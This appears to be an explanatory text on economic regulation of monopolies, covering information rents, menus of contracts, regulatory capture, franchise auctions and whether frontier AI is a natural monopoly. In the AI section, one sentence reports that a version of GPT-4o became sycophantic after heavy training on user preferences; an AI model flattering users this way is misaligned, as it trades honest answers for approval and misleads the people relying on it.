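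A firm that reports a cost of 30 per unit must at least break even, or it will refuse to operate. A price of 30 with no extra payment would let it break even, but a firm with a cost of 20 could then claim that its cost is 30, sell 70 units and earn 10 on each, for a profit of 700. The regulator must offer the lower-cost firm at least as much to report honestly, so it sets a price of 20 and adds a payment of 700. This 700 is the firm's information rent, the profit a regulator must leave a firm because the firm knows something the regulator does not.

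The rent depends on how much a high-cost firm sells, because a low-cost firm that lies earns 10 on each of those units. The regulator can therefore reduce the rent by raising the high-cost price above 30. Raising it by d loses d²/2 of surplus when the firm's cost is high, because customers give up some water worth more to them than the 30 it costs to supply. When the cost is low, the rent falls by 10d. The regulator values moving that money from the firm to customers at half its amount, or 5d. The two cases are equally likely, so the regulator maximizes 5d − d²/2, which gives d = 5. The high-cost price becomes 35 and the rent falls to 10 × 65 = 650.

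| Report | Price | Units sold | Extra payment to the firm | Profit if its cost is 20 | Profit if its cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My cost is 20" | 20 | 80 | +650 | 650 | −150 |
| "My cost is 30" | 35 | 65 | −325 | 650 | 0 |

A low-cost firm earns the same whether or not it reports its cost honestly, so a slightly larger payment would make it strictly prefer honesty. A high-cost firm would lose 150 by claiming a low cost. It also has to hand back the 325 it earns from charging 35.

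In general, the high-cost price is

p = c_H + (c_H − c_L) × (1 − α) × φ/(1 − φ),

where c_H and c_L are the two possible costs, φ is the probability of the low one and α is the weight on profit. If the low cost has a probability of four in five, the price rises to 50 and the rent falls to 500. If profit counts as much as consumer surplus (α = 1), the regulator has no reason to reduce the rent and the price stays at 30. Loeb and Magat's scheme is the best policy in that case.

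The regulator therefore commits to a price it knows is inefficient. Once the firm has truthfully reported a cost of 30, everybody can see that 35 is too high. But the price has to stay there, because otherwise a low-cost firm would have claimed a cost of 30 too.

### When the regulator cannot pay the firm

Most utility regulators have no authority to tax or subsidise firms. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, studied the same problem without such payments and found conditions under which an ordinary price cap is the best policy. If the town cannot do without the service, the cap should let a firm with the highest possible cost just break even.

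In the example, that means a cap of 30. Each policy's score in the table is consumer surplus plus half of profit, averaged over the two possible costs.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| No regulation | 1,413 |
| Price cap of 30 | 2,625 |
| Honest reporting, high-cost price of 30 | 2,650 |
| Honest reporting, high-cost price of 35 | 2,656 |
| Regulator knows the cost | 2,825 |

The cap achieves nearly all of the available improvement, and Baron and Myerson's deliberate distortion adds only 6, because the two possible costs are close together. If they were 20 and 60, the cap would have to be 60 to guarantee water, which is what a low-cost monopolist would charge anyway. That cap would score 1,200, against 1,700 for the best policy with payments. A cap of 20 would score 1,600, but the town would have no water if the cost turned out to be 60. Amador and Bagwell show that a cap too low for high-cost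 firms to operate can be the best policy for an inessential service.

Wei and Zou (2025) consider a regulator whose only tool is a tax on each unit sold. They find simple conditions under which the best policy is a "progressive price cap", which leaves prices below a benchmark untaxed and uses the tax to discourage higher ones.

### Observed cost and hidden effort

Baron and Myerson assumed that the regulator never sees the firm's costs, but real regulators have the firm's accounts. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) therefore assumes that the regulator observes the final cost but does not know how much of it was unavoidable.

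Suppose a utility has to build a treatment plant. Without special effort, it would cost $100 million on good ground and $110 million on bad ground. The two are equally likely, and only the firm has surveyed the site. Careful management would cut $10 million from either figure, but the extra work would impose a burden on the firm equivalent to $5 million, which wouldn't appear in its accounts. Cutting $5 million would impose a burden of only $1.25 million, because the easiest savings come first. If the final bill is $100 million, the regulator can't tell whether the firm had good ground and made no special effort or had bad ground and worked hard.

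The table compares contracts by what customers pay, in millions of dollars.

| Contract | Good ground | Bad ground | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimburse actual cost | 100 | 110 | 105 |
| One fixed price | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Choice of a fixed price of 95 or reimbursement | 95 | 110 | 102.5 |
| Best menu | 96.25 | 106.25 | 101.25 |
| Regulator knows the ground | 95 | 105 | 100 |

Reimbursement leaves the firm no rent but gives it no reason to make an effort. A single fixed price induces full effort, but it has to be 105 to cover the firm's spending and effort on bad ground, so on good ground the firm gains 10. In this example the two contracts cost the same on average.

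The regulator does better by letting the firm choose between a fixed price of 95 and reimbursement. If the ground is good, the firm can accept the fixed price, spend 90 and put in effort worth 5. If the ground is bad, it would lose 10 at that price, so it chooses reimbursement. The regulator learns from the choice what kind of ground the firm has. A set of terms designed for this purpose is called a menu of contracts.

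The regulator can improve the menu by asking for some effort on bad ground. It pays 106.25 for a plant that costs exactly 105, and the extra 1.25 compensates the firm for the effort of saving 5. But a firm with good ground could then let its costs rise to 105 and keep the 1.25 as profit, so the regulator must raise the fixed price to 96.25. Asking for the full saving of 10 on bad ground would be efficient, but it would raise the rent on good ground to 5.

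When the firm's natural cost could take many values, the best menu offers a range of contracts. A firm with the lowest natural cost takes a fixed price and makes the efficient effort to cut costs. Firms with higher natural costs choose contracts that reimburse more of their spending, and those with the highest may get full reimbursement and make no effort. Armstrong and Sappington point out that the inefficiency has moved from the price to the cost. Customers pay the firm's realized marginal cost, but a firm with a high natural cost does less to reduce it than would be efficient.

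### How much a simple menu achieves

A regulator would struggle to design dozens of contracts, each suited to a different possible cost. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, showed that if every natural cost within the range is equally likely, a choice between one fixed price and full reimbursement can secure at least three quarters of the gain from the best possible menu. In the treatment plant example, which has only two possible costs, the simple choice saves 2.5 compared with full reimbursement, or two thirds of the 3.75 that the best menu saves.

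Chu and Sappington found in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts* that the simple menu can do much worse when the range of possible costs is wide and high costs are likely, capturing less than 20 per cent of the possible gain in one such case. A fixed price that most firms would accept gives large rents to those with the lowest costs, and few firms would accept a price low enough to avoid this. They suggested replacing the fixed price with a lump sum plus a set fraction of the firm's costs. This captures over 80 per cent of the gain in the same case, and at least 73 per cent in every case their proof covers.

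Other work supports simplicity for different reasons. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, found that Rogerson's two contracts minimise the most a buyer might have to pay when it does not know how burdensome the firm finds effort. Brown and Sappington (2018), in *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation of Distributed Energy*, studied how to reward electricity distributors for managing the costs of projects such as local generation. They found that letting the utility choose among cost-sharing rules typically improved very little on a single well-chosen rule, so a menu may not be worth offering at all.

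### Yardstick competition

If several similar monopolies serve different places, the regulator can use each one's costs to judge the others. Andrei Shleifer set out the theory of this method, yardstick competition, in 1985. In its simplest form, the regulator sets each firm's price at the average cost of its peers.

Suppose three water companies have costs of 20, 22 and 27 per unit, and each may charge the average of the other two companies' costs. The company with a cost of 20 may charge 24.5, so it earns 4.5 per unit. The company with a cost of 27 may charge only 21, so it loses 6. If that company cuts its cost by 3, its price does not change and it keeps the whole saving, while the other two companies' prices fall by 1.5 each. Every company has as much reason to cut costs as it would under a permanent fixed price, and customers still benefit from the savings.

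The regulator needs comparable companies, though it doesn't need to know what an efficient company would spend. If the third company's cost is 27 because its territory is mountainous, a price of 21 will bankrupt it however well it is run. The regulator can adjust for differences it can measure, such as terrain or population density. The company will then look for further differences to point out, and the regulator again has to judge claims about costs that the company understands better. For this reason, British ministers rejected Littlechild's single X for ten water authorities.

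The companies could also agree to let their costs rise together. If all three spent 5 more per unit, all their prices would rise by 5 and none would lose. Each would still gain by breaking the agreement, because cutting its own costs would not lower its price. A monopoly that serves a whole country has no domestic peers, so the regulator would have to compare it with firms abroad or in a different industry.

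### Audits

David Baron and David Besanko added audits to the Baron–Myerson model in 1984. A firm gains by exaggerating its costs, so the regulator should audit firms that report high costs and penalise those whose actual costs turn out to be low.

In the water example, a low-cost firm needs a rent of 650 because it could earn that much by claiming a cost of 30. If the regulator audits a quarter of such claims and fines a firm 1,200 when it finds a cost of 20, the expected fine is 300, so the rent can fall to 350. A fine of 2,800 would raise the expected fine to 700, and the regulator could then set the high-cost price at the efficient 30 and leave the low-cost firm no rent.

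A regulator could therefore deter lying cheaply by combining very large fines with rare audits, but only if the audits are accurate. If a firm honestly reports an expected cost of 30 and then has a lucky year, the auditor may find a cost of 20 and fine it for lying. The law may also limit fines, and a firm cannot pay more than it has.

An audit also shows only what the firm spent, so a low-cost firm can protect its claim of high costs by actually spending 30, like the firm in the Vogelsang–Finsinger example. Expenses such as comfortable offices or an overstaffed department fall between false invoices and idleness, since they benefit managers but count as genuine costs. Laffont and Tirole extended their model in 1992 to cover this kind of padding.

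### Menus in practice

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, introduced a menu of contracts for electricity distribution companies in its 2004 price review and later named it the information quality incentive. Each company forecast what it would need to spend. A company with a low forecast got a smaller allowance but also a bonus and a larger share of any savings. Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018) traces the British approach to a version of Laffont and Tirole's model with a continuous range of contracts.

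The table shows three entries from a simplified menu of this kind. All amounts are percentages of the regulator's estimate of necessary spending, and the last three columns show what the company gains or loses.

| Company's forecast | Allowance | Share of savings or overruns | Bonus | Spends 100 | Spends 120 | Spends 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 40% | +2.5 | **+4.5** | −3.5 | −11.5 |
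| 120 | 110 | 30% | +0.6 | +3.6 | **−2.4** | −8.4 |
| 140 | 115 | 20% | −2.4 | +0.6 | −3.4 | **−7.4** |

A company that expects to spend 120 loses 2.4 if it forecasts 120 and more if it gives either of the other forecasts. An honest forecast is the company's best choice whatever it expects to spend.

This holds only if the company's forecast doesn't affect the regulator's estimate, but regulators usually base their estimates partly on what companies submit. Suppose a company that can do the work for 100 forecasts 120, and the regulator raises its own estimate from 100 to 110 in response. Every allowance in the menu then rises by a tenth, and the company gains about 8 instead of 4.5. The company can therefore profit from exaggerating its costs, even though the menu would give it no reason to do so if the estimate were fixed.

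Ofgem dropped the menu from the price controls that began in 2021. It had found the scheme complicated and had come to doubt that it led companies to submit better forecasts. A new incentive rewarded or penalised companies according to the quality of their business plans, and companies kept a larger share of savings where Ofgem was more confident in its own cost estimates. Escobar and Pulgar (2016) quote Vogelsang's observation that the US Federal Communications Commission tried menus in price regulation and abandoned them after a few years.

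### An estimate for American electricity

Few regulators have used anything close to the best menu, so economists must estimate its benefits from how firms behave under other rules. *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Optimal Incentive Regulation* (Abito, 2020) does this for American electric utilities with high-sulphur coal plants, using data from 1988 to 1999.

Abito separated a utility's natural cost from its effort to cut costs by comparing years with and without a rate case. Because of regulatory lag, a utility has little reason to save while a case is open but keeps any savings it makes afterwards. Abito found that utilities burned about 4 to 6 per cent more fuel per unit of electricity during a rate case than in the year after it. He treated costs in rate case years as natural costs and attributed the later improvement to effort.

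He used these figures to simulate four forms of regulation. Under full reimbursement, utilities earn no rent but make no effort to cut costs. A single fixed price high enough for the least efficient utility brings costs down the most, but gives utilities $540 million a year more in information rents than Laffont and Tirole's best menu. That menu improves welfare by $686 million a year compared with full reimbursement, equivalent to an 11 per cent cut in electricity prices. Letting each utility choose between one fixed price and full reimbursement achieves at least 65 per cent of this gain, and about three quarters of them would choose the fixed price.

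The $686 million probably overstates what a real commission could gain by switching. The comparison assumes that utilities under the existing system never make an effort, but Abito's own evidence shows that they do between rate cases. He estimates that utilities' sulphur emissions would have been 5.9 million tons with no effort and 4.2 million with efficient effort. Actual emissions were about 5.5 million tons, so by this measure utilities were already achieving about a quarter of the reduction that efficient effort would have brought.

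The method also depends on why rate cases happen. A utility may file when its costs are temporarily high for some outside reason, in which case effort would not explain their later fall. Abito read summaries of about 50 cases and found that disputes over capital and permitted returns usually prompted them. He also adjusted his estimates for the cases' timing. He acknowledges that commissions may be able to observe some of the differences between utilities that he treats as hidden. If so, the utilities' advantage and the gain from a menu would be smaller.

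### What the models assume

The regulator has to know what the firm wants. It can calculate a rent of 650 because it knows that the firm maximizes profit, and so can work out what the firm would gain by lying. If the managers of the high-cost waterworks cared about size instead, and valued each unit sold as much as 12 of profit, they would claim a cost of 20, because selling 15 more units would be worth 180 to them and cost the firm only 150. The same menu would then lead to false reports and losses.

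The regulator must also know the range of possible costs. A firm with a cost of 15 would accept the terms meant for 20 and earn 1,050. A firm with a cost of 40 would lose money on either option and refuse both, leaving the town without water. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (2019) looks for a policy that works fairly well whatever the firm's costs and customers' demand turn out to be. If the regulator cares only about consumers, a price cap minimises its worst possible regret.

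Whether a regulator must leave a firm a rent to get honest cost reports depends partly on what the firm is hiding. Suppose that a waterworks with a marginal cost of 20 has a fixed cost 750 higher than one with a marginal cost of 30, and that the regulator can observe neither cost. The regulator can promise to set the price at the reported marginal cost and pay the corresponding fixed cost. A low-marginal-cost firm that lied would gain 700 on its sales but lose 750 in fixed-cost payments. A high-marginal-cost firm that lied would receive the extra 750 but lose 800 on its sales. Both therefore tell the truth, and neither earns a rent. Armstrong and Sappington show that this works whenever the difference in fixed costs falls within a certain range, which in this example is 700 to 800. A regulator who is wrong about how costs vary may therefore pay a rent that isn't needed to get an honest report.

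Commitment is harder to secure. Once the firm has reported a cost of 20, the regulator could cancel the payment of 650 without affecting the efficient price. A firm that expects this will not report its low cost. This is the source of the ratchet effect. Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018) adds that such a firm may also invest too little in reducing its costs. The regulator can find it difficult to keep its promise even when nobody wants to exploit the firm. After a report of 30, cutting the price from 35 to 30 and adjusting the payment would benefit customers without harming the firm. But if low-cost firms expect that price cut, their rent goes back up to 700.

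Finally, the rent exists only if the firm is free to refuse, because the regulator then has to offer terms that a high-cost firm will accept. If the regulator could force the waterworks to sell at 20 whatever its cost, a low-cost firm would earn no rent and a high-cost firm would lose 800. In the models, the firm learns its costs and decides whether to take part before it commits any money. A utility with pipes already in the ground has much less freedom to leave, and its investors rely on the courts to protect them from terms that impose a loss.

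## Capture, and regulation that outlasts the monopoly

The regulator in Baron and Myerson's model wants to help customers and lacks only information. Real regulators also have careers, budgets and friends that the firm they oversee can affect. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. It can make a commission too lenient towards a real monopoly, and it can also keep regulation in place after the monopoly has gone.

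### Stigler's argument

For much of the twentieth century, most economists assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures such as monopoly. George Stigler rejected this public-interest account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

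Firms cannot coerce people as governments can, so they have reason to want that power on their side. Because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, Stigler expected industries to prefer limits on entry, followed by restrictions on substitutes and official price-fixing. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, for example, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

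Voters put up with such policies because each voter loses little. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. The $5 billion came to about $25 for each American, too little to make most people study the policy, let alone organise against it. In an industry with only a few firms, each firm has a lot at stake and cannot easily leave the lobbying to others. In return for favourable policies, the firms give politicians votes, campaign money and jobs.

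Stigler's own evidence was thin. He studied the weight limits that 48 states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back their new competitors. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railways with short hauls had the most to lose. States where the average rail haul was 100 miles longer let four-wheeled trucks weigh about 2,900 pounds more, after allowing for road quality and the number of farm trucks. He also tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier. Nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he predicted.

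### Rules that help both firms and the public

Several contributors to *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) dispute Stigler's claim. Cass Sunstein, who reviewed federal regulations for the Obama administration, calls it false. Carmakers, for example, strongly opposed a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, accepts that industries often resist new regulation, but he thinks the theory better explains what happens once regulation is in place, when the industry has the strongest reason to follow the regulator's work.

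A rule can also favour large firms and still serve the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug safety trials, which established companies can afford more easily than small ones. In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter adds that a neutral regulator may treat older firms more favourably just because it has more data on them. Proving capture therefore requires evidence not only that an incumbent gained from a rule, but also that its influence changed the decision and that the public lost as a result.

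### An agency that hides what it knows

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, revised 1991) models how a captured agency could deceive the legislators above it, which Stigler did not explain. In the model, Congress sets the terms, an agency investigates, and only the firm always knows its costs. Sometimes the agency finds proof that the costs are low. It cannot forge proof, but it can claim to have found nothing, which lets the firm keep its information rent.

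In the earlier treatment plant example, a firm with good ground earned a rent of $1.25 million under the best menu. Suppose an inspector has an even chance of finding out whether the ground is good. If she proves it is, the regulator offers a fixed price of $95 million and the rent disappears, so the firm would spend up to $1.25 million to keep her quiet. Secret favours are inefficient, so suppose the firm must spend $2 to give her something she values at $1. A legal reward of $625,000 for proof of good ground is then enough to keep her honest.

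The regulator can do better by making the inspector's silence less valuable to the firm. If the regulator asks for a saving of $4 million on bad ground instead of $5 million when she finds nothing, the rent on good ground falls to $0.8 million and her reward to $0.4 million. A plant on bad ground then costs $106 million instead of $105 million, but this is still the cheapest policy on average. Nobody takes a bribe in the model, but customers still pay for the threat of bribery because the firm has weaker incentives to cut costs.

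A group has power in this model only if it gains from keeping Congress uninformed. Customers who want more output prefer an informed Congress, so they have no reason to pay the agency to stay silent. Residents who suffer from the firm's pollution want less output, and an uninformed Congress chooses less, so they benefit from the agency's silence, as the firm does. If the firm is too important to shut down, giving the residents more influence raises the firm's rent.

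In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue that the prospect of a well-paid job can capture regulators more effectively than a bribe, because other regulators can see that the firm rewards leniency. Agrell and Gautier, in *A Theory of Soft Capture*, consider the evidence for both bribes and job offers scarce and inconclusive, and instead model a regulator that relies on information the firm supplies. Sunstein calls it "epistemic capture" when regulators sincerely believe a partial version of the facts. This is a particular risk where the firms employ most of the experts, as in AI.

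### Evidence from electricity

Stigler's interest in the subject grew out of a 1962 study with Claire Friedland. About two thirds of American states had begun regulating electricity companies before 1920. Stigler and Friedland compared prices across states in the early 1920s, allowing for income, urbanization, fuel prices and the share of hydropower. Prices in the regulated states were less than 5 per cent lower, a difference too uncertain to count as evidence of any effect.

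That figure was wrong. Peltzman explains in Chicago Booth Review's *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (1993) that the study coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which made the estimated effect ten times smaller. The study also used common logarithms, which shrank the estimate by a further factor of about 2.3. With both errors corrected, the same data imply that regulation cut prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. The estimate is still statistically weak, so the study cannot show whether regulation worked.

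The comparison has other problems. Companies in "unregulated" states usually operated under city franchises, so the study compared two kinds of public control. States also chose whether to regulate. Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that states that regulated early already had lower prices than the others, and that prices and profits rose after regulation began. His result fits Stigler's theory better than Stigler's own study does.

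*Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) tests whether the way a state chooses its utility commissioners affects electricity prices. When a governor appoints them, voters judge the governor on many issues, so favouring a utility loses few votes. When voters elect the commissioners, electricity prices are the main issue. Besley and Coate examined residential, commercial and industrial prices from the 1960s onwards in 40 states that never changed their system, and found evidence that elected commissioners favour consumers more. Besley cites similar evidence from telephone rates. He also cites utilities' credit ratings, which suggest that elected commissioners reduce utilities' profits, so lower prices may mean less investment.

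States that elect their commissioners may differ in other ways from states that appoint them. *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies* (Guerriero 2006) adjusted for such differences and found that electing regulators had no effect of its own, although electing judges did. Later estimates with a similar adjustment showed lower prices with elected regulators and with elected judges.

The FirstEnergy case in Ohio involved outright bribery. In 2019 the state passed a law granting more than $1 billion to two nuclear plants then owned by a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, an electricity company. The company had secretly put about $60 million into a political group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House. A jury convicted him in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The subsidy would have cost a household 85 cents a month, the kind of small, scattered loss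 that Stigler described. Legislators repealed it in 2021, after the arrests.

FirstEnergy also admitted paying Sam Randazzo $4.3 million in return for official favours, shortly before he became chairman of Ohio's utility commission. While he was chairman, the commission dropped a requirement that the company's utilities file a rate case in 2024. A utility whose costs have fallen can profit from delaying a rate case. Randazzo denied wrongdoing and died in 2024 before trial.

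Laffont and Tirole's remedy depends on an honest Congress, because Congress has to reward the agency for reporting what it finds. But in Ohio the company paid the leading legislator too. Utilities can also legally spend money to support the people who are meant to check them. Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, spent $650,000 backing a candidate for state attorney general, according to AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power*. Twenty states have approved funding for members of the public to take part in utility cases, which partly offsets the companies' advantage.

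### Auctioning the monopoly

Harold Demsetz's idea of auctioning the franchise would avoid much of this. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), he argued that even where one firm is the cheapest supplier, many firms can compete to become that supplier.

Suppose several companies could run the waterworks from the earlier examples at a fixed cost of 1,200 and a marginal cost of 20. They will bid the price down to the break-even level of 40, and the town doesn't have to know their costs. If the best company's only rival has a fixed cost of 1,500, the rival needs a price of 50 to break even, so the best company can win with a bid just below 50 and earn a profit of nearly 300. An auction therefore needs several capable bidders who don't collude. Even then, the price will equal average cost, which is above the efficient price of 20.

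Oliver Williamson replied in 1976 that the hard part begins after the auction. No one writing a 20-year contract can foresee every change in costs and technology. If the contract fixes the price, an unforeseen change may bankrupt the company or make it very rich. If the contract ties the price to costs, the town has to check the company's accounts, much as a utility commission does.

The town could hold a new auction every few years, but the incumbent, whose pipes are a sunk cost, could underbid any newcomer that had to lay its own. The town could make the incumbent sell its pipes to the winner, but someone would then have to value them using the incumbent's records. The incumbent's staff also have knowledge of the system that a sale can't transfer.

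Williamson illustrated this with cable television in Oakland, California. In 1970 the city awarded its franchise to Focus Cable, which offered basic service for $1.70 a month. The next lowest bid was $3.48. Construction then fell behind schedule, costs were higher than expected, and the company asked for easier terms. Cancelling the contract would have left the city with a half-built network and another auction to run, so it accepted a smaller system than the company had promised and made other concessions.

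A single troubled franchise cannot show how often this happens. Mark Zupan later found that cities had replaced the incumbent in only 7 of more than 3,500 cable renewals, which fits Williamson's view that incumbents have an advantage. But Zupan also found that companies offered much the same terms at renewal as in new franchises, so incumbents may not have exploited that advantage much. Williamson thought auctions would work better for services such as local air routes, because an airline that loses a route can fly its planes elsewhere.

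### From railways to trucks

Unlike a franchise, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways, had no expiry date. By 1930, trucks carried about 4 per cent of freight between American cities and were taking business from the railways. This competition weakened the original case for controlling railway prices, but in 1935 Congress extended the commission's control to interstate trucking, with the railways' support.

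A new trucking company now had to prove that the public needed its service, and existing companies could object. Trucking had never been a natural monopoly, and Stigler thought economies of scale gave no respectable case for restricting entry. The number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, even though the freight they carried grew enormously.

Established truckers soon became the system's main defenders. Peltzman saw this in 1970 and 1971, when he was on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and worked on a plan to let trucks and railways compete more freely. Truckers and their unions lobbied hard against it, while the railways and shippers who stood to gain hardly lobbied at all. Gerald Ford, who led the Republicans in the House, told the officials that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan failed.

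As president a few years later, Ford asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation, which had made falling prices politically valuable, and to the billions of dollars the government was spending on bankrupt railways. Congress loosened controls on railways and trucking in 1980, 45 years after it had extended them to trucking. Moot (2004) notes that the wave of deregulation surprised social scientists. If the industry controlled its regulator, as Stigler argued, it should have been able to keep the protection. Peltzman concedes that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins and ends.

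Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House's regulatory review office, puts the gains from deregulating transport and telecommunications at 7 to 9 per cent of GDP, which makes sense only as a share of those industries' output. She also describes the gains as tens of billions of dollars a year, whereas 7 per cent of American GDP in 1990 was over $400 billion.

### Review dates and exit tests

A review date makes rules lapse unless legislators renew them. With one in place in 1971, the truckers would have had to get a bill passed rather than just stop one. An exit test sets out what the review should establish before the rules lapse.

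The review should apply the cost test to the service customers want, not to the technology the regulator already oversees. A second railway on the same route might have been wasteful in 1935, but many shippers only needed their freight moved and could hire a truck. The review should also estimate how much money a newcomer would be unable to recover if it left the market, since trucks, unlike track, can move to another route.

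While the law keeps competitors out, applications for licences are much more informative than the number of competitors. The trucking regulator was receiving more than 5,000 applications a year by the late 1960s. The resale price of a licence shows how much protection from competition is worth. The best comparison is with parts of the market that are exempt from regulation. When courts exempted the trucking of fresh and frozen poultry in the 1950s, the Department of Agriculture found that rates fell by about a third.

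A market may be competitive for most customers but not for the rest. Congress kept some protection for captive rail shippers in 1980 for this reason. Electricity needed a similar division between power plants, which can compete, and local lines, which mostly cannot.

The reviewers must also check whether competitors can control prices when supplies are tight. California opened its electricity market in the late 1990s, and traders manipulated it in 2000 and 2001. Phenomenal World puts the damage at $40 billion to $50 billion. Firms can also capture the deregulation process by persuading officials to remove rules that still protect customers.

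The agency should not run the review alone, because its staff may lose their jobs if the rules lapse, and because the protected firms will supply much of the evidence. The law also needs to protect money companies have already spent prudently, or each review will bring a new risk of hold-up.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an argument for regulating AI companies early, before a consolidated monopolist can resist, but rejects the case for doing so now. In trucking, however, early regulation created a group of protected firms that fought to keep it.

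## Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

People who call AI a natural monopoly may mean any of three things. They may mean that one developer could serve everybody at lower cost than several could, which is the economic definition. They may be predicting that one developer will take the whole market. Or they may fear that one developer will get far ahead of the others because its AI speeds up its own research. Each could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

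The debate is mostly about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer trains such a model once and then adapts it to many uses. Chips and cloud computing are separate markets with their own cost structures.

### The case for

Training a model is expensive, but answering a query with it (inference) takes little computing time. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that the average computing cost of a query therefore falls as a system answers more of them, which suggests that costs are subadditive. His second argument concerns a network effect rather than the cost test. The first system on the market collects data from its users before any competitor can, and those data improve the system, which then attracts more users.

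Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, applied the cost argument to large AI models. OpenAI had spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, then the leading model. The same model can plan a holiday or find errors in code, so a developer can spread that cost across many industries. Newcomers also needed chips, data and experienced engineers, all of which were scarce. Vipra and Korinek thought the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, while competition among less advanced models would be intense. They considered user data a minor factor at the time.

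They added in a footnote that a single producer would be the most efficient arrangement, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates the cost. Google's 2023 merger of its two AI laboratories is a small example of the saving. Vipra and Korinek report that the merger was mainly meant to avoid duplicated effort.

The market then changed quickly. Korinek and Vipra's April 2024 draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found OpenAI and Google far ahead, with scores of about 90 on a widely used knowledge test against 81 for the next company. By November, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, according to their paper *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The journal version of that paper (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) still finds large economies of scale and scope,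 but concludes only that they "may create a tendency" towards concentration.

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) for the research organisation RAND, took a more systematic approach. The study drew up general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapted them to the way developers produce foundation models, and applied them to the market of the time. It looked at pre-trained models not yet adapted to particular tasks. Most of the training cost arises in pre-training, although customers usually buy a finished service. Like the other early studies, it came before cheap Chinese models and new training methods changed the debate.

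### The case against

Goldstein and Salib reply that the frontier is only part of the market. Other developers, which they call fast followers, soon offer models nearly as good for much less. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in late 2024. That was about a twentieth of the cost of training GPT-4, and V3 was better than GPT-4. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that the GPT-4 figure also leaves out research, and that others can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

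They give two reasons to expect fast following to continue. According to a 2024 estimate, better methods halve the computing needed to train a model to a given standard about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with the computing used in training. If it rose with the tenth root of computing, for example, doubling performance would take 1,024 times as much computing, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would still reach 79 per cent of its performance.

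Goldstein and Salib argue that developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This requires well-designed problems, not data from many users. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic. But user data may become an advantage again. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could use customer feedback directly in reinforcement learning, which would help them stay ahead of open-weight models.

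Customers also want different things. Some prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's. Others use one for programming and the other for mathematics, so they may pay for both.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are small relative to sales. They estimate the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of answering ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, compared with expected OpenAI revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. These figures are a year old, and the $1 billion was speculative.

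Their price comparison is more clearly out of date. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor. Prices for the newest models haven't kept falling. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives October prices that work out at $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The later models are much better, so customers still get more for their money, but a developer near the frontier can evidently charge more per token than OpenAI did for GPT-5.

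### One developer may still be the cheapest

These arguments do not show that AI fails the cost test. Suppose Goldstein and Salib's figures described the whole market, with training at $1 billion per developer and inference at $5 billion in total. Regardless of revenue, one developer would spend $6 billion to serve all the customers, while two would spend $7 billion because each has to train a model.

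Goldstein and Salib compare a model to a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second company may be able to build another as cheaply as the first could. But a developer can copy a trained model onto any number of chips without training it again, so the comparison fits data centres better than models. Falling costs don't stop duplication from being wasteful either. Goldstein and Salib accept that if the cost of railway track halved every eight months, a second line would still be wasteful, though the waste would soon be insignificant.

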